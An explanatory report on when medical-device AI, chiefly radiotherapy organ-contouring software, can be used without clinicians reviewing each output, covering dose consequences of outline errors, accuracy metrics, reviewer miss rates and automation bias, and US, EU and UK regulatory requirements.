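# Validation standards for using AI outputs in medical devices without case-by-case human review

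## What changes when nobody checks each output?

Medical devices increasingly include software that turns a patient's data into a result, such as the outline of an organ on a scan, a screening diagnosis or a change in insulin dose. For much of this software, a qualified person checks each result before anyone uses it, which is called per-case review. Validation standards for use without per-case review are the rules and tests that determine when a hospital may rely on the software alone. They cover what a device may do, how many cases its manufacturer must test, how large an error is tolerable and what monitoring continues after release.

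Organ segmentation is a good running example because software already does it in routine care and people still check the result. Segmenting an organ means marking which points of a scan belong to it. Radiotherapy departments call this contouring.

### From scan to dose

About half of cancer patients receive radiotherapy, which treats cancer with radiation, according to *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026). Treatment starts with a CT scan, a stack of cross-sectional X-ray images. On those images, someone contours, or outlines, the target and the organs at risk. The target is the tumour and nearby tissue that may hold microscopic disease. Organs at risk are healthy organs whose dose must stay below a limit. Their edges are mostly visible on the scan, but much of the target is not, so doctors have to infer its extent from tumour biology and the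 patient's history. Experts therefore disagree more about the target, and organs at risk are easier to automate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first commercial deep-learning tool for radiotherapy contouring in 2018.

AI can save clinicians a lot of time, but reviewing its output uses up much of the saving. In *Clinical evaluation of the efficacy of limbus artificial intelligence software*, Starke, Poxon and colleagues (2024) timed oncologists at St Bartholomew's Hospital in London on prostate patients whose lymph nodes also needed treatment. Outlining everything by hand took about 56 minutes. The software took less than two minutes, but checking and editing its outlines took the oncologists another 29.

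Planning software then simulates how radiation travels through the body and adjusts the beams until the target gets its prescribed dose and each organ at risk stays under its limit. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* lists typical limits for the head and neck: a maximum below 45 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose) for the spinal cord, a maximum below 54 Gy for the brainstem and a mean below 26 Gy for the parotid salivary glands. If the computed doses are within the limits, a physician and a medical physicist can approve the plan. However, the software computes the dose to the outlined region, because the outline is its only information about where the organ is.

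An outline that misses part of an organ leaves that part unprotected, and the dose report still looks fine. If an outline spills into the target, the planning software shields tissue that it should irradiate. Starke and colleagues rebuilt 20 approved prostate plans using the unedited organ outlines and the oncologists' own targets, then recalculated the doses on the anatomy as clinicians had drawn it. Fifteen plans passed, but five covered too little of the target. The department wants 98% of the target to receive at least 95% of the prescribed dose, and in these five plans the figure ranged from 88.3% to 97.2%. In four of them, the software had labelled part of the seminal vesicles, which lay inside the target, as bowel. In one plan, 1.7 cubic centimetres of real bowel received 52 Gy, where the protocol allows 0.01 cubic centimetres.

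False alarms seem to be more common than hidden overdoses. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) measured the doses that 34 men had received, using both the software's outlines and the clinicians'. The software's outlines turned a pass into a fail in five bladder cases and seven rectum cases. They turned a fail into a pass only once, by understating the dose to the most heavily irradiated part of a rectum by 4.25 Gy. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* reports the same imbalance across 29 organs, with 24.6% of dose-limit violations appearing only on the automatic outlines and 1.7% only on the manual ones. False alarms can still do harm, since a planner who believes one may reduce the dose to the tumour, as happened in the London plans.

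Other studies found no harm. In *Evaluation of a prostate SBRT planning workflow using auto‐segmentation and knowledge‐based planning*, a study of a short, high-dose form of radiotherapy, 20 plans built on unedited outlines were checked against the clinicians' outlines and met the bladder limits as often as the reference plans did. *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* reports no difference in target coverage or organ dose between plans on edited and unedited outlines. The position of the structure relative to the dose probably explains much of the disagreement between studies. *Clinical acceptance and dosimetric impact of automatically delineated elective target*, a study of head and neck patients, reports that leaving minor errors uncorrected changed the dose significantly only where the structure lay on a steep gradient, where dose falls off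 over a short distance. An error of a few millimetres can therefore matter in one patient but not in another. An error is a gross failure if it is so large or so badly placed that using the output could change treatment.

### Scoring an output

To call an outline wrong, testers need an answer to compare it with. That answer is the reference standard, and it usually comes from experts or from a better test. For outlines the commonest comparison is the Dice score. If A is the set of points the expert marked and B the set the software marked, then

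Dice = 2|A∩B| / (|A| + |B|)

where |A| is the number of points in A and A∩B the points that appear in both. Suppose an expert marks 100 points as rectum, the software marks 80, and 72 points are common to the two. The score is 2 × 72 / 180, or 0.80. Identical outlines score 1 and outlines with no overlap score 0. The score ignores where the mismatch lies, and the bowel outlines in the London study had a respectable median of 0.83.

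Other outputs are yes-or-no judgements, as is a human reviewer's verdict. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a test or reviewer flags, and specificity is the share of problem-free cases that they leave unflagged. If a reviewer checks 10 faulty outlines and 90 sound ones, and flags 8 of the faulty ones and 9 of the sound ones, their sensitivity is 80% and their specificity is 90%.

Any such percentage comes from a limited number of cases, so the true rate may differ. A confidence bound is the lowest or highest true rate still compatible with the results at a stated level of confidence. Five compromised plans out of 20 is a rate of 25%, but a standard binomial calculation at 95% confidence gives bounds of roughly 9% and 49%.

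Developers also distinguish three kinds of testing. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, for instance that every slice of an outline reaches the planning system. Analytical validation measures how closely the outputs match the reference standard on the kind of patients the device will serve. Clinical validation tests whether using the outputs gives those patients an acceptable result, which for an outline means a plan that stays within the dose limits on the real anatomy.

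### Who looks, and when

Under per-case review, a qualified person checks every output before it is used. Under selective review, software selects which outputs a person checks, and the rest go straight into use. Coverage is the share used unchecked, so if the software sends 30 outlines in 100 to an oncologist, coverage is 70%. Patient safety then depends partly on how well the software selects outputs for review. A hospital can also use all outputs without prior review and audit a sample later.

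An audit can show that the software has started to fail, for example on a new scanner, but it comes late for the patients in the sample. Radiotherapy has long had a similar late check, called chart rounds. *Chasing Zero Harm in Radiation Oncology* describes these as usually weekly meetings where the team reviews the chart of every patient who has started treatment since the last meeting. *Assessing initial plan check efficacy using TG 275 failure modes* reports that in one department, problems raised at these meetings rarely changed anyone's care, because treatment was already under way. In 2012 the department began reviewing prescriptions and outlines daily, before planning, and 28% of cases needed some modification.

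How much lateness matters depends on what the output does. Software that highlights a possible polyp during a colonoscopy informs a doctor, who then decides. An insulin pump that adjusts its own delivery has already acted by the time anyone reviews its output. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of slides from an FDA official, describes autonomous devices as ones that perform tasks or make decisions "with limited or no human intervention", and its examples include both insulin pumps and imaging aids. The risks it lists include an error that the machine carries out before the user can interrupt it. For questions about review, it is more useful to call a device autonomous only if its output takes effect without a clinician confirming the individual case. Regulators impose different legal duties at different degrees of autonomy.

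An organ outline falls between the two. It delivers no radiation, but the planning software acts on it, and people still approve the plan afterwards. They may miss a faulty outline because the doses they see are computed from it. *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a related mistake, a wrong safety margin around the target. The plans met the coverage objectives on the wrong target, but when the dose was evaluated on the correct one, the median dose reaching 98% of the prostate region fell from 59.0 Gy to 56.2 Gy, below the required 57 Gy.

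### What reviewers catch and miss

Court and colleagues tested how well reviewers catch errors. Five medical physicists examined 20 automatically generated prostate plans, five of which contained planted input errors, without seeing the form on which the user had typed the inputs. They caught 80% of the wrong prescriptions and raised no false alarms about correct ones. They did much worse on margins. Two physicists never commented on margins and missed every margin error. The other three caught all four margin errors but also flagged many sound plans, with specificities of 13%, 31% and 63%. Including "NonStandardMargin" in the structure's name did not help. The physicists all came from one institution, and the planted errors were human data-entry mistakes rather than faulty outlines, so the percentages may not apply to organ segmentation.

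In an earlier test of the same planning system, reported in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023) deleted ten slices from the outline of a cervical cancer target and asked physicists to approve it. After a software bug forced a restart with a shorter set of cases, every physicist missed the gap. This is thin evidence, because the test involved only four physicists and was interrupted. Trainee oncologists checking the prescription form caught 75% of planted errors at first, and a new group caught all of them after the team redesigned the layout. The catch rate evidently depends on the form's layout as well as on the reviewer. Group review also misses errors. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study of chart rounds in which 45% of simulated plan errors went undetected.

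Some of these misses are simple oversights. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, is a more specific problem. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) tested for it in Essen by having 13 physicians correct bladder cancer targets outlined by three algorithms. The physicians did not know which algorithm had produced each outline. The study focused on 13 patches where two of the algorithms differed by more than 5 millimetres and a nearby landmark, such as the edge of the pubic bone, established the true position. In 151 of 169 comparisons, the outline that started worse also ended worse, whereas perfect correction would have removed the difference. On average, about 70% of the original error remained after correction. The most effective physician left 43% of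 it and the least effective left all of it. More than two years of contouring experience helped only modestly.

The study used targets, which are harder to judge than organs at risk, and the team chose places where the algorithms disagreed badly. It also never had physicians draw the target from scratch, so it is hard to distinguish deference to the machine from difficulty seeing the boundary.

*Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning* (Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison, using two experienced oncologists and a reference standard that three specialists had agreed on. The software alone had a Dice score, which measures overlap, of 0.74 on the prostate target. The first oncologist scored 0.85 by hand and 0.81 when correcting the software's outline; the second scored 0.83 and 0.80. The first oncologist's score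 on the rectum also fell, from 0.84 by hand to 0.81 with correction. On the bladder and the heads of the thigh bones, which have clearer edges, correcting the software gave about the same overlap as drawing by hand, or slightly better. Correcting the software's outlines also raised the two oncologists' agreement with each other on the target from 0.78 to 0.89, even though both moved further from the reference, so closer agreement between reviewers does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

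Arjmandi and colleagues also suggest that the oncologists may have consciously decided that the outline was good enough and that further editing was not worth the time. New plans built on each set of outlines all met the clinical criteria. This supports their explanation only weakly, because the team appears to have scored each plan on the outline it was built from, and such a score cannot reveal an error in the outline.

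Besides catching mistakes, reviewers adjust accurate outputs to fit local protocols. In London the software outlined the head and neck of each thigh bone, but the local protocol called for the head alone, so clinicians routinely deleted 5 to 6 centimetres of accurate outline. A hospital that stops reviewing needs another way to make that adjustment.

Reviewers miss some errors, so the safety lost by dropping review depends on how many they catch. In a hypothetical case, software makes 2 gross failures per 100 outlines. If reviewers catch 70% of them, 0.6 per 100 reach treatment, and unreviewed software would have to fail no more often than that to be equally safe. If reviewers catch 95%, the limit is 0.1 per 100, six times stricter. Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, report extremely low gross failure rates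 for head and neck organs, and suggest that inspection of every outline could end in the near future if sufficiently accurate quality checks replace it. It is harder to estimate how many gross failures reviewers catch. The experiments on reviewers used planted or hand-picked errors and small groups of clinicians, and none measured how often a clinician in ordinary practice misses a gross failure in an organ at risk.

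## What do regulators require before outputs are used unreviewed?

The general device rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom set no minimum number of test cases and no maximum error for AI outputs. The manufacturer proposes both for the device's intended use, which is its statement of what the device is for, who uses it and how. A regulator or an independent assessor then decides whether the evidence is good enough. The general rules also do not require a person to check every output. When they must, the requirement usually comes from the intended use or from a separate law, such as the UK's rules on medical radiation.

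### Who sets the numbers?

In the United States, the most detailed general document is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guide to what manufacturers should submit when they apply to sell an AI device. The FDA recommends that they justify their sample size by showing that the study has adequate statistical power, meaning a good chance of proving that the device meets its target if it does. It also recommends that they set acceptance criteria, the results a device must reach to pass, before testing begins and justify them clinically. The guide gives no general figure for either. The closest it comes to a minimum is an example: data from at least three geographically diverse US sites "may be appropriate". The FDA sets more specific conditions, called special controls, for some types of device.

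European law takes the same approach. Under Article 61 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), the manufacturer specifies and justifies the level of clinical evidence, which must suit the device and its intended purpose (the EU's term for intended use). For diagnostic and measuring devices, the manufacturer also states the limits of accuracy. The EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand, but it does not set the thresholds.

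A single tolerance for all outlines would be too strict for some and too loose for others, because the harm from an outline error depends on where it lies. But without one, two manufacturers with similar products can propose different criteria, and a hospital may find it hard to compare them.

Manufacturers generally use ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, to judge whether a device is safe enough. It defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer lists what could go wrong, estimates each risk and compares it with acceptability criteria it has already set. It then adds controls and judges the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains. The standard requires manufacturers to set these criteria but does not specify an acceptable level of risk.

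The probability of harm is often split into two parts:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

where P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Take the earlier hypothetical software that makes 2 gross failures per 100 outlines, with reviewers who catch 70% of them. P₁ is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.006. If one in ten of the failures that reach treatment causes serious harm, P₂ is 0.1 and the result is 6 harms per 10,000 outlines. Without review, P₁ rises to 0.02 and the result is 20 per 10,000. ISO 14971 gives the manufacturer a way to make this comparison, but the manufacturer must argue that 20 is acceptable, or add another control that brings it down.

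The standard also ranks the controls, with safer design first, protective measures in the device second, and warnings, instructions and training last. An instruction to check every outline belongs to the last group, which makes it easier to argue for replacing review with, say, an automatic check that blocks implausible outlines, provided the manufacturer can show that the residual risk is no worse. The MDR uses the same ranking and requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk.

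### How the United States makes review a condition of use

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines how a manufacturer gets permission to sell. All devices must meet general controls, basic duties such as registration and proper labelling. Class II covers moderate-risk devices, which must also meet any special controls for their type, and Class III covers high-risk devices. The table combines Agler's account of the routes to market with the FDA's draft position on monitoring.

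| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer must show | Plan for monitoring performance after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Class II, with a similar device already on the market | Substantial equivalence to that device, called the predicate | Generally not necessary |
| De Novo | Class II, with no predicate | That general and special controls make the device acceptably safe and effective | Possible special control |
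| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III | Safety and effectiveness of the device itself | Possible condition of approval |

Under the 510(k) route, an AI device must be equivalent to an older device, which need not use AI. The FDA requires the new device to have the same intended use and not to raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Suppose the intended use of an existing contouring tool includes a clinician reviewing and editing every outline. A company that wants to sell a similar tool for unreviewed use has to show what happens to errors that nobody corrects, which the evidence for the existing tool does not cover. The FDA would probably treat this as a different question of safety, in which case the company would need the De Novo route or a PMA.

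The intended use also limits how the manufacturer can promote the tool. If the labelling tells clinicians to review each outline, the manufacturer cannot promote unreviewed use without new authorisation, however accurate the tool has become. The FDA regulates devices, not the practice of medicine, so a doctor who skips the review does not necessarily break device law, but is using the product in a way its manufacturer has not validated. The hospital would then need its own evidence, and would probably be in a weaker position if a patient were harmed.

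Removing the clinician may move a device into a higher class. In August 2026 Agler, a deputy office director at the FDA, told a military health research meeting that classification "may change when autonomy is added", and that a class II device may then require premarket approval (PMA). Her slides list ways to control the added risk, including clinical studies, tests of how people use the device and validation of the algorithm. However, the talk was not formal guidance, and the slides do not specify how much autonomy would trigger the change. She advised manufacturers to consult the FDA early, which is consistent with case-by-case negotiation.

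### Why contouring software cannot use the decision-support exemption

Some medical software escapes these requirements because US law does not count it as a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
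- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Contouring software fails the first condition because its input is a CT scan, whether or not anyone reviews the result. The FDA's examples of disqualifying functions include identifying normal or abnormal structures in an image, and contouring reasonably fits that description. Software that doesn't use images would still fail the last condition if its manufacturer intended people to use the output unreviewed, so software intended for unreviewed use remains subject to the device rules.

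The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with another version on 29 January. The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Such software still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One example is software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the software instead predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA will still regulate it as a device. The 2022 version had excluded software that produces a risk score, according to Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles.

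The FDA also removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions from the third condition, according to Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026). Urgency still matters under the last condition, as Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* (2026) points out, because a professional with no time to examine a recommendation cannot review it independently.

None of this changes much for software that reads scans. In the FDA's examples, software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and suggests a diagnosis can benefit from the new policy, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the summary. If the same software analyses the image to produce the findings, it remains a device. Bill Lotter, a radiology AI researcher whom Carey interviewed for *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, also expects little effect on traditional radiology AI.

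On 7 January 2026 the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, leaving manufacturers with less official advice on general standards of evidence. The FDA has not necessarily abandoned the approach in that guidance, since its decision-support guidance of 29 January still refers to the international version of the document as an existing policy.

### What evidence the FDA asks for

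The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices gives more detail on the quality of test data than on the quantity. It recommends that developers keep test cases away from the people building the software and generally take them from hospitals that did not supply the training data. Software can learn the quirks of one hospital's scanners or patients, and a test at the same hospital would not expose this. Manufacturers who rely heavily on foreign data should explain how well it represents US patients and practice.

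If the reference standard comes from clinicians, the FDA asks how many took part, what qualifications and information they had, and how they settled disagreements. It recommends that they first work without seeing each other's answers. It also asks for an assessment of how much they disagreed. This is a particular concern for outlines, because part of the software's apparent error may be disagreement between experts.

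Software can perform well on average but badly for a particular group of patients. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 patients, the software fails in 1% of 900 patients with ordinary anatomy and 10% of 100 patients with a hip implant. The overall failure rate of 1.9% looks fine if the groups aren't reported separately. The FDA asks for results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, hospital and scanner, among other factors. A group needs to be large enough for a firm statistical conclusion only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. Software can therefore pass while its performance in smaller groups remains quite uncertain. This uncertainty matters more without case-by-case review, because a reviewing clinician might catch the errors in patients with implants.

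The FDA also distinguishes the performance of the software alone from that of a person using it. For software that helps doctors interpret images, the main evidence is usually a reader study, in which clinicians work with and without the software. The better the clinicians are at correcting the software, the less such a study reveals about the raw output. In unreviewed use, the raw output reaches the patient, so the standalone results matter more. For example, if a contouring tool passes because oncologists produce good outlines with its help, that result does not show that the tool's outlines are good enough without them.

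Testing also has to match the product on sale. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify the version they tested and to assess how any differences in the released version could affect safety. Manufacturers can get some later updates authorised in advance through a change control plan.

Performance may decline after release as patients, scanners or clinical practice change, which is called drift. The FDA warns that users may be less likely to notice drift when a device is used in a highly automated process, yet it generally does not require a monitoring plan under 510(k). Manufacturers must still report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but they can do so only if someone recognises that the software was at fault. Clinicians who now edit outlines every day are well placed to notice when a tool starts to fail. A hospital that stops reviewing outlines would lose that warning, and the standard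 510(k) requirements would not necessarily replace it.

The draft dates from 7 January 2025, and the FDA still listed it as a draft in July 2026. The final version was on the FDA's "B-list" for the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines the B-list as guidance to publish "as resources permit", behind the priority documents on the A-list. No final version seems to have appeared by early October. Even a final version would contain recommendations, not binding requirements. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, open for comment until 19 October 2026, carries even less weight because it is a discussion paper, not draft guidance.

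### How much clinical testing have US devices had?

In a review in *PLOS Digital Health*, Lunde (2026) counted 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025, then searched a trial registry and the medical literature for studies of them. Only 34 devices (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, one that enrols patients and follows them forward in time. Twelve had posted results. Three (0.2%) had been assessed on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

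The count is good evidence that the FDA often authorises AI devices without public proof that they improve patients' health. The other 1,323 devices may still have been tested. A manufacturer can compare its software with expert answers on stored scans and submit the results to the FDA without registering a trial or publishing a paper. The search would miss such a study, and could also miss a trial whose registration did not name the device.

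Outcomes such as death are also a poor test for some software. A study that recalculates doses on the correct anatomy can detect a dangerous outline long before a difference in survival appears. The count has a bigger limitation for unreviewed use, because it does not separate devices whose outputs clinicians check from those whose outputs take effect directly. Most of the 1,357 devices could have adequate evidence for reviewed use but not for unreviewed use.

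### The European Union: does human oversight mean checking every output?

The MDR has four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). Manufacturers can generally certify class I software themselves. For the higher classes, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, assesses the manufacturer's evidence.

Rule 11 of the MDR determines the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is class IIa by default. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The class depends on how severe the consequences could be, and the rule does not mention whether a clinician checks the output.

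Autonomy can still affect the class. Under guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents the national authorities, the class depends partly on how much the software influences the decision. For a critical condition, the guidance suggests class III if the software itself provides the diagnosis or treatment, but IIa if it only informs the clinician. Rule 22 assigns class III to treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines the patient's care, such as closed-loop systems. As in the United States, taking the clinician out of the decision can therefore lead to stricter scrutiny.

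Every device also needs a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assesses whether clinical data support its claims. The data may come from its own studies or from published studies of an equivalent device. For software, the Coordination Group's guidance calls for evidence that the output is medically meaningful, that the software computes it accurately and that using it achieves the intended clinical result. Class III devices usually need a clinical investigation. For other devices, the manufacturer can sometimes rely on bench tests alone if it justifies doing so. After release, the manufacturer keeps updating the evaluation with data from routine use.

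The AI Act classes any AI device that needs a notified body as high-risk, which adds further duties. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Oversight measures should be proportionate to the system's risk, autonomy and context.

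There is a strong case that the oversight required by Article 14 does not mean checking every output. The article has a separate rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, under which at least two people must generally verify each match before anyone acts on it. This rule would be largely unnecessary if oversight already meant checking every output. The reference to autonomy also supports this reading, since the Act was evidently written with the expectation that some high-risk systems will act with little human involvement.

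The counterargument is that a person cannot disregard an output they never see. If an outline goes straight into treatment planning without a practical chance to intervene, nobody can use the power to override it. Article 14 most plausibly allows unreviewed outputs but requires someone to be in a position to notice problems and act on them. A hospital might meet this requirement with selective review, alarms for unusual outlines and the authority to suspend the software. Courts have not settled the question, because the duty does not yet apply to medical devices.

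The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the EU AI Act, moved the start of the Act's high-risk duties for AI in medical devices and other regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amending law was in force by late July 2026. Stand-alone systems on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses face an earlier date, 2 December 2027. IPN's summary of the European Parliament's March 2026 amendments notes that some medical devices may fall into this group. Emergency triage software is a likely candidate because the list mentions it.

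Device manufacturers wanted not only a delay but also to have the AI requirements applied through the existing device regulations, so that they would have a single set of rules to follow. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) sets out the industry association's case for this. The Parliament's amendments would have moved in that direction, but the final law kept medical devices under both the MDR and the AI Act.

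In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the MDR that include rewriting Rule 11. The current classes remain in force unless the Parliament and the member states adopt a new text. Moving some software to a lower class could also narrow the AI Act's reach, since a device that no longer needs a notified body would generally fall outside the high-risk duties that apply through the MDR.

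### The United Kingdom: device law and radiation law

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which derive from older EU directives. It also accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark. The 2002 regulations contain no general ban on autonomous AI and no special approval route for it. In its guidance, the MHRA asks software manufacturers to define the intended purpose precisely, including the patients, users and setting. A manufacturer that wants its software's outputs used without confirmation therefore has to say so and provide evidence for that use. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their devices after release.

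The MHRA is still working out how to regulate newer forms of AI. Its AI Airlock programme lets companies test products alongside the regulator to find gaps in the current rules. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that FDA and MHRA officials discussed better frameworks for generative AI at an industry conference in Boston.

For scans and X-rays, radiation law is the firmer constraint. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require employers to ensure that a clinical evaluation of the outcome of each medical exposure is recorded. They assign responsibilities to employers and health professionals, and do not provide for software to take on any of them. It is therefore hard to see how an AI reading of a chest X-ray could serve as the only evaluation, even if the MHRA's rules allowed the device to be sold for that purpose.

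The requirement is less clear for organ outlines, which are an intermediate step in planning treatment. A rule that someone must evaluate each exposure does not obviously require them to inspect every outline. For radiotherapy, the regulations separately require the practitioner, the professional responsible for the exposure, to ensure that the dose to the target is individually planned and its delivery appropriately verified. A hospital could argue that approving the plan satisfies this duty, but that argument is weaker if the practitioner has no independent reason to trust the outlines on which the plan's doses are based.

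## How close to the right answer must each output be?

Regulators leave the numbers to the manufacturer, which has to set a tolerance (the largest acceptable error in a single output) and an acceptance criterion for the whole test, such as a minimum average score or a minimum share of outputs within tolerance. For an outline, the manufacturer can express the tolerance as an overlap, a distance, a volume or a dose, and the same outline may pass on one measure and fail on another.

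### Overlap and distance

A single minimum Dice score for every organ would be simple, but the score depends heavily on size. Suppose an organ is a sphere with a radius of r millimetres and the software draws it 1 mm too small all round. The overlap is then the smaller sphere, so

Dice = 2(r − 1)³ / (r³ + (r − 1)³)

The score is 0.95 for a sphere with a radius of 30 mm, about the size of a partly filled bladder. For a sphere with a radius of 5 mm, about the size of a pea, the score is 0.68, although the edge is wrong by the same distance. A threshold of 0.90 would allow an edge error of 1.9 mm all round on the large sphere but only 0.3 mm on the small one, which is less than the width of a typical CT pixel. One threshold would therefore be lenient for large organs and almost impossible to meet for small ones.

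Distance metrics avoid this problem. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between two outlines. If A and B are now the surfaces of the two outlines, testers measure from each point on A to the nearest point on B and keep the longest of these distances, h(A,B). They repeat this from B to A and take the larger result:

h(A,B) = max over a in A of (min over b in B of the distance from a to b)

H(A,B) = max{h(A,B), h(B,A)}

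Surface-distance measures need both directions, from the expert's surface to the software's and back, because the software's outline can have an extra spur. Every point on the expert's surface may be close to the software's surface, while the tip of the spur is far from the expert's.

A single stray point can determine the Hausdorff distance, so many studies report HD95, which replaces the maximum distance with the 95th percentile. *Segment Anything Pancreas* (2026), a study of pancreas outlines for radiotherapy, calculates the percentile in each direction and keeps the larger. HD95 is more stable than the maximum, but it leaves out the worst 5% of the surface.

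Surface Dice measures how much of the two surfaces lies within a chosen distance τ of each other:

Surface Dice = (area of A within τ of B + area of B within τ of A) / (area of A + area of B)

The table shows how the metrics treat the two spheres.

| Sphere drawn 1 mm too small | Dice | Hausdorff distance | Surface Dice at τ = 3 mm | Volume lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mm radius | 0.95 | 1 mm | 1 | 10% |
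| 5 mm radius | 0.68 | 1 mm | 1 | 49% |

The distance metrics treat both spheres alike, which can also be misleading. At τ = 3 mm, software could shrink the small sphere to a radius of 2 mm, leaving 6% of its volume, and still score a perfect surface Dice, so small organs need a smaller τ. *Segment Anything Pancreas* reports surface Dice at 3 and 5 mm, but states that these distances are not clinical acceptance thresholds. A manufacturer that uses surface Dice still has to justify its choice of τ.

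Local errors are another reason to use more than one metric. If an outline is perfect except for a 20 mm spur covering 3% of its surface, its Hausdorff distance is 20 mm, but its HD95 is close to zero and its surface Dice is about 0.98. The last two scores look good even if the spur runs into the tumour.

### What an average can hide

Averaging even a good metric can hide complete failures. In a hypothetical test of 50 patients, the software gets a Dice score of 0.92 in 48 cases and 0 in the other two, where it missed the organ completely. The mean is (48 × 0.92 + 2 × 0) / 50, or 0.88. If the acceptance criterion is a mean of at least 0.85, the device passes despite missing the organ in 4% of patients. The median is even less useful, because it is 0.92 with or without the two failures.

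Distance metrics such as the Hausdorff distance are undefined when the software draws no outline, because there is no surface to measure from. Leaving these cases out of the average removes the worst failures from the result. Testers should count missing outlines separately or give them a fixed penalty, and decide which before testing.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Accelerated Pancreatic Volume Loss as a Potential Pre-Diagnostic Imaging Biomarker* examined whether shrinkage of the pancreas is an early sign of cancer, using commercial software with a reported Dice score of 0.84 to outline the organ. The researchers inspected every outline and excluded 42 scans from the control group because the software had included tissue outside the pancreas or missed part of it. Without inspection, those errors would have entered the volume measurements. The researchers could not have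 worked out from the score of 0.84 how often such errors would occur.

### From millimetres to clinical effect

Ideally, a tolerance would reflect the harm an error could do. For a limit on the maximum dose, a rough version is

tolerance in mm ≈ (dose limit − dose in the plan) / dose gradient in Gy per mm

Suppose a plan gives the outlined brainstem a maximum of 50 Gy, and the limit is 54 Gy. If the dose rises by 4 Gy per millimetre towards the tumour, and the outline stops 1 mm short of the brainstem's true edge, the dose at that edge reaches the limit. If the dose rises by only 0.5 Gy per millimetre, the outline can stop 8 mm short before this happens.

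The software draws the outline before anyone has designed the treatment plan, so nobody knows the dose gradient yet. A manufacturer can assume the steepest gradient it expects, which makes the tolerance strict everywhere. It can instead recalculate test patients' doses on the correct anatomy, as Starke and colleagues did in London. That measures the effect on dose directly, but the result may not apply to a hospital that uses a different planning technique.

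For outputs that feed into a measurement or a diagnosis, the equivalent test is whether the error changes the conclusion. *Automatic segmentation of hepatic metastases on DWI images* applied this test to software that outlines tumours that have spread to the liver. It compared the treatment-response category based on the software's outlines with the category based on the reference standard. The study measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. In the test set, kappa was 0.51 for the software and 0.48 and 0.30 for two radiologists. The software's 95% interval ran from 0.23 to 0.79, so the study was too small to rank them.

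Volume alone is a weak test for radiotherapy, because an outline can have exactly the right volume in the wrong place.

### Expert disagreement as a benchmark

Many developers base the required accuracy on interobserver variability, the disagreement between experts doing the same task on the same case. If experts cannot agree to within 3 mm, it seems unreasonable to require software to match one of them to within 1 mm. *Statistical framework for validation without ground truth of choroidal thickness changes detection*, a study of a layer at the back of the eye, treats software as on a par with a group of experts if it agrees with each of them at least as often as they agree among themselves.

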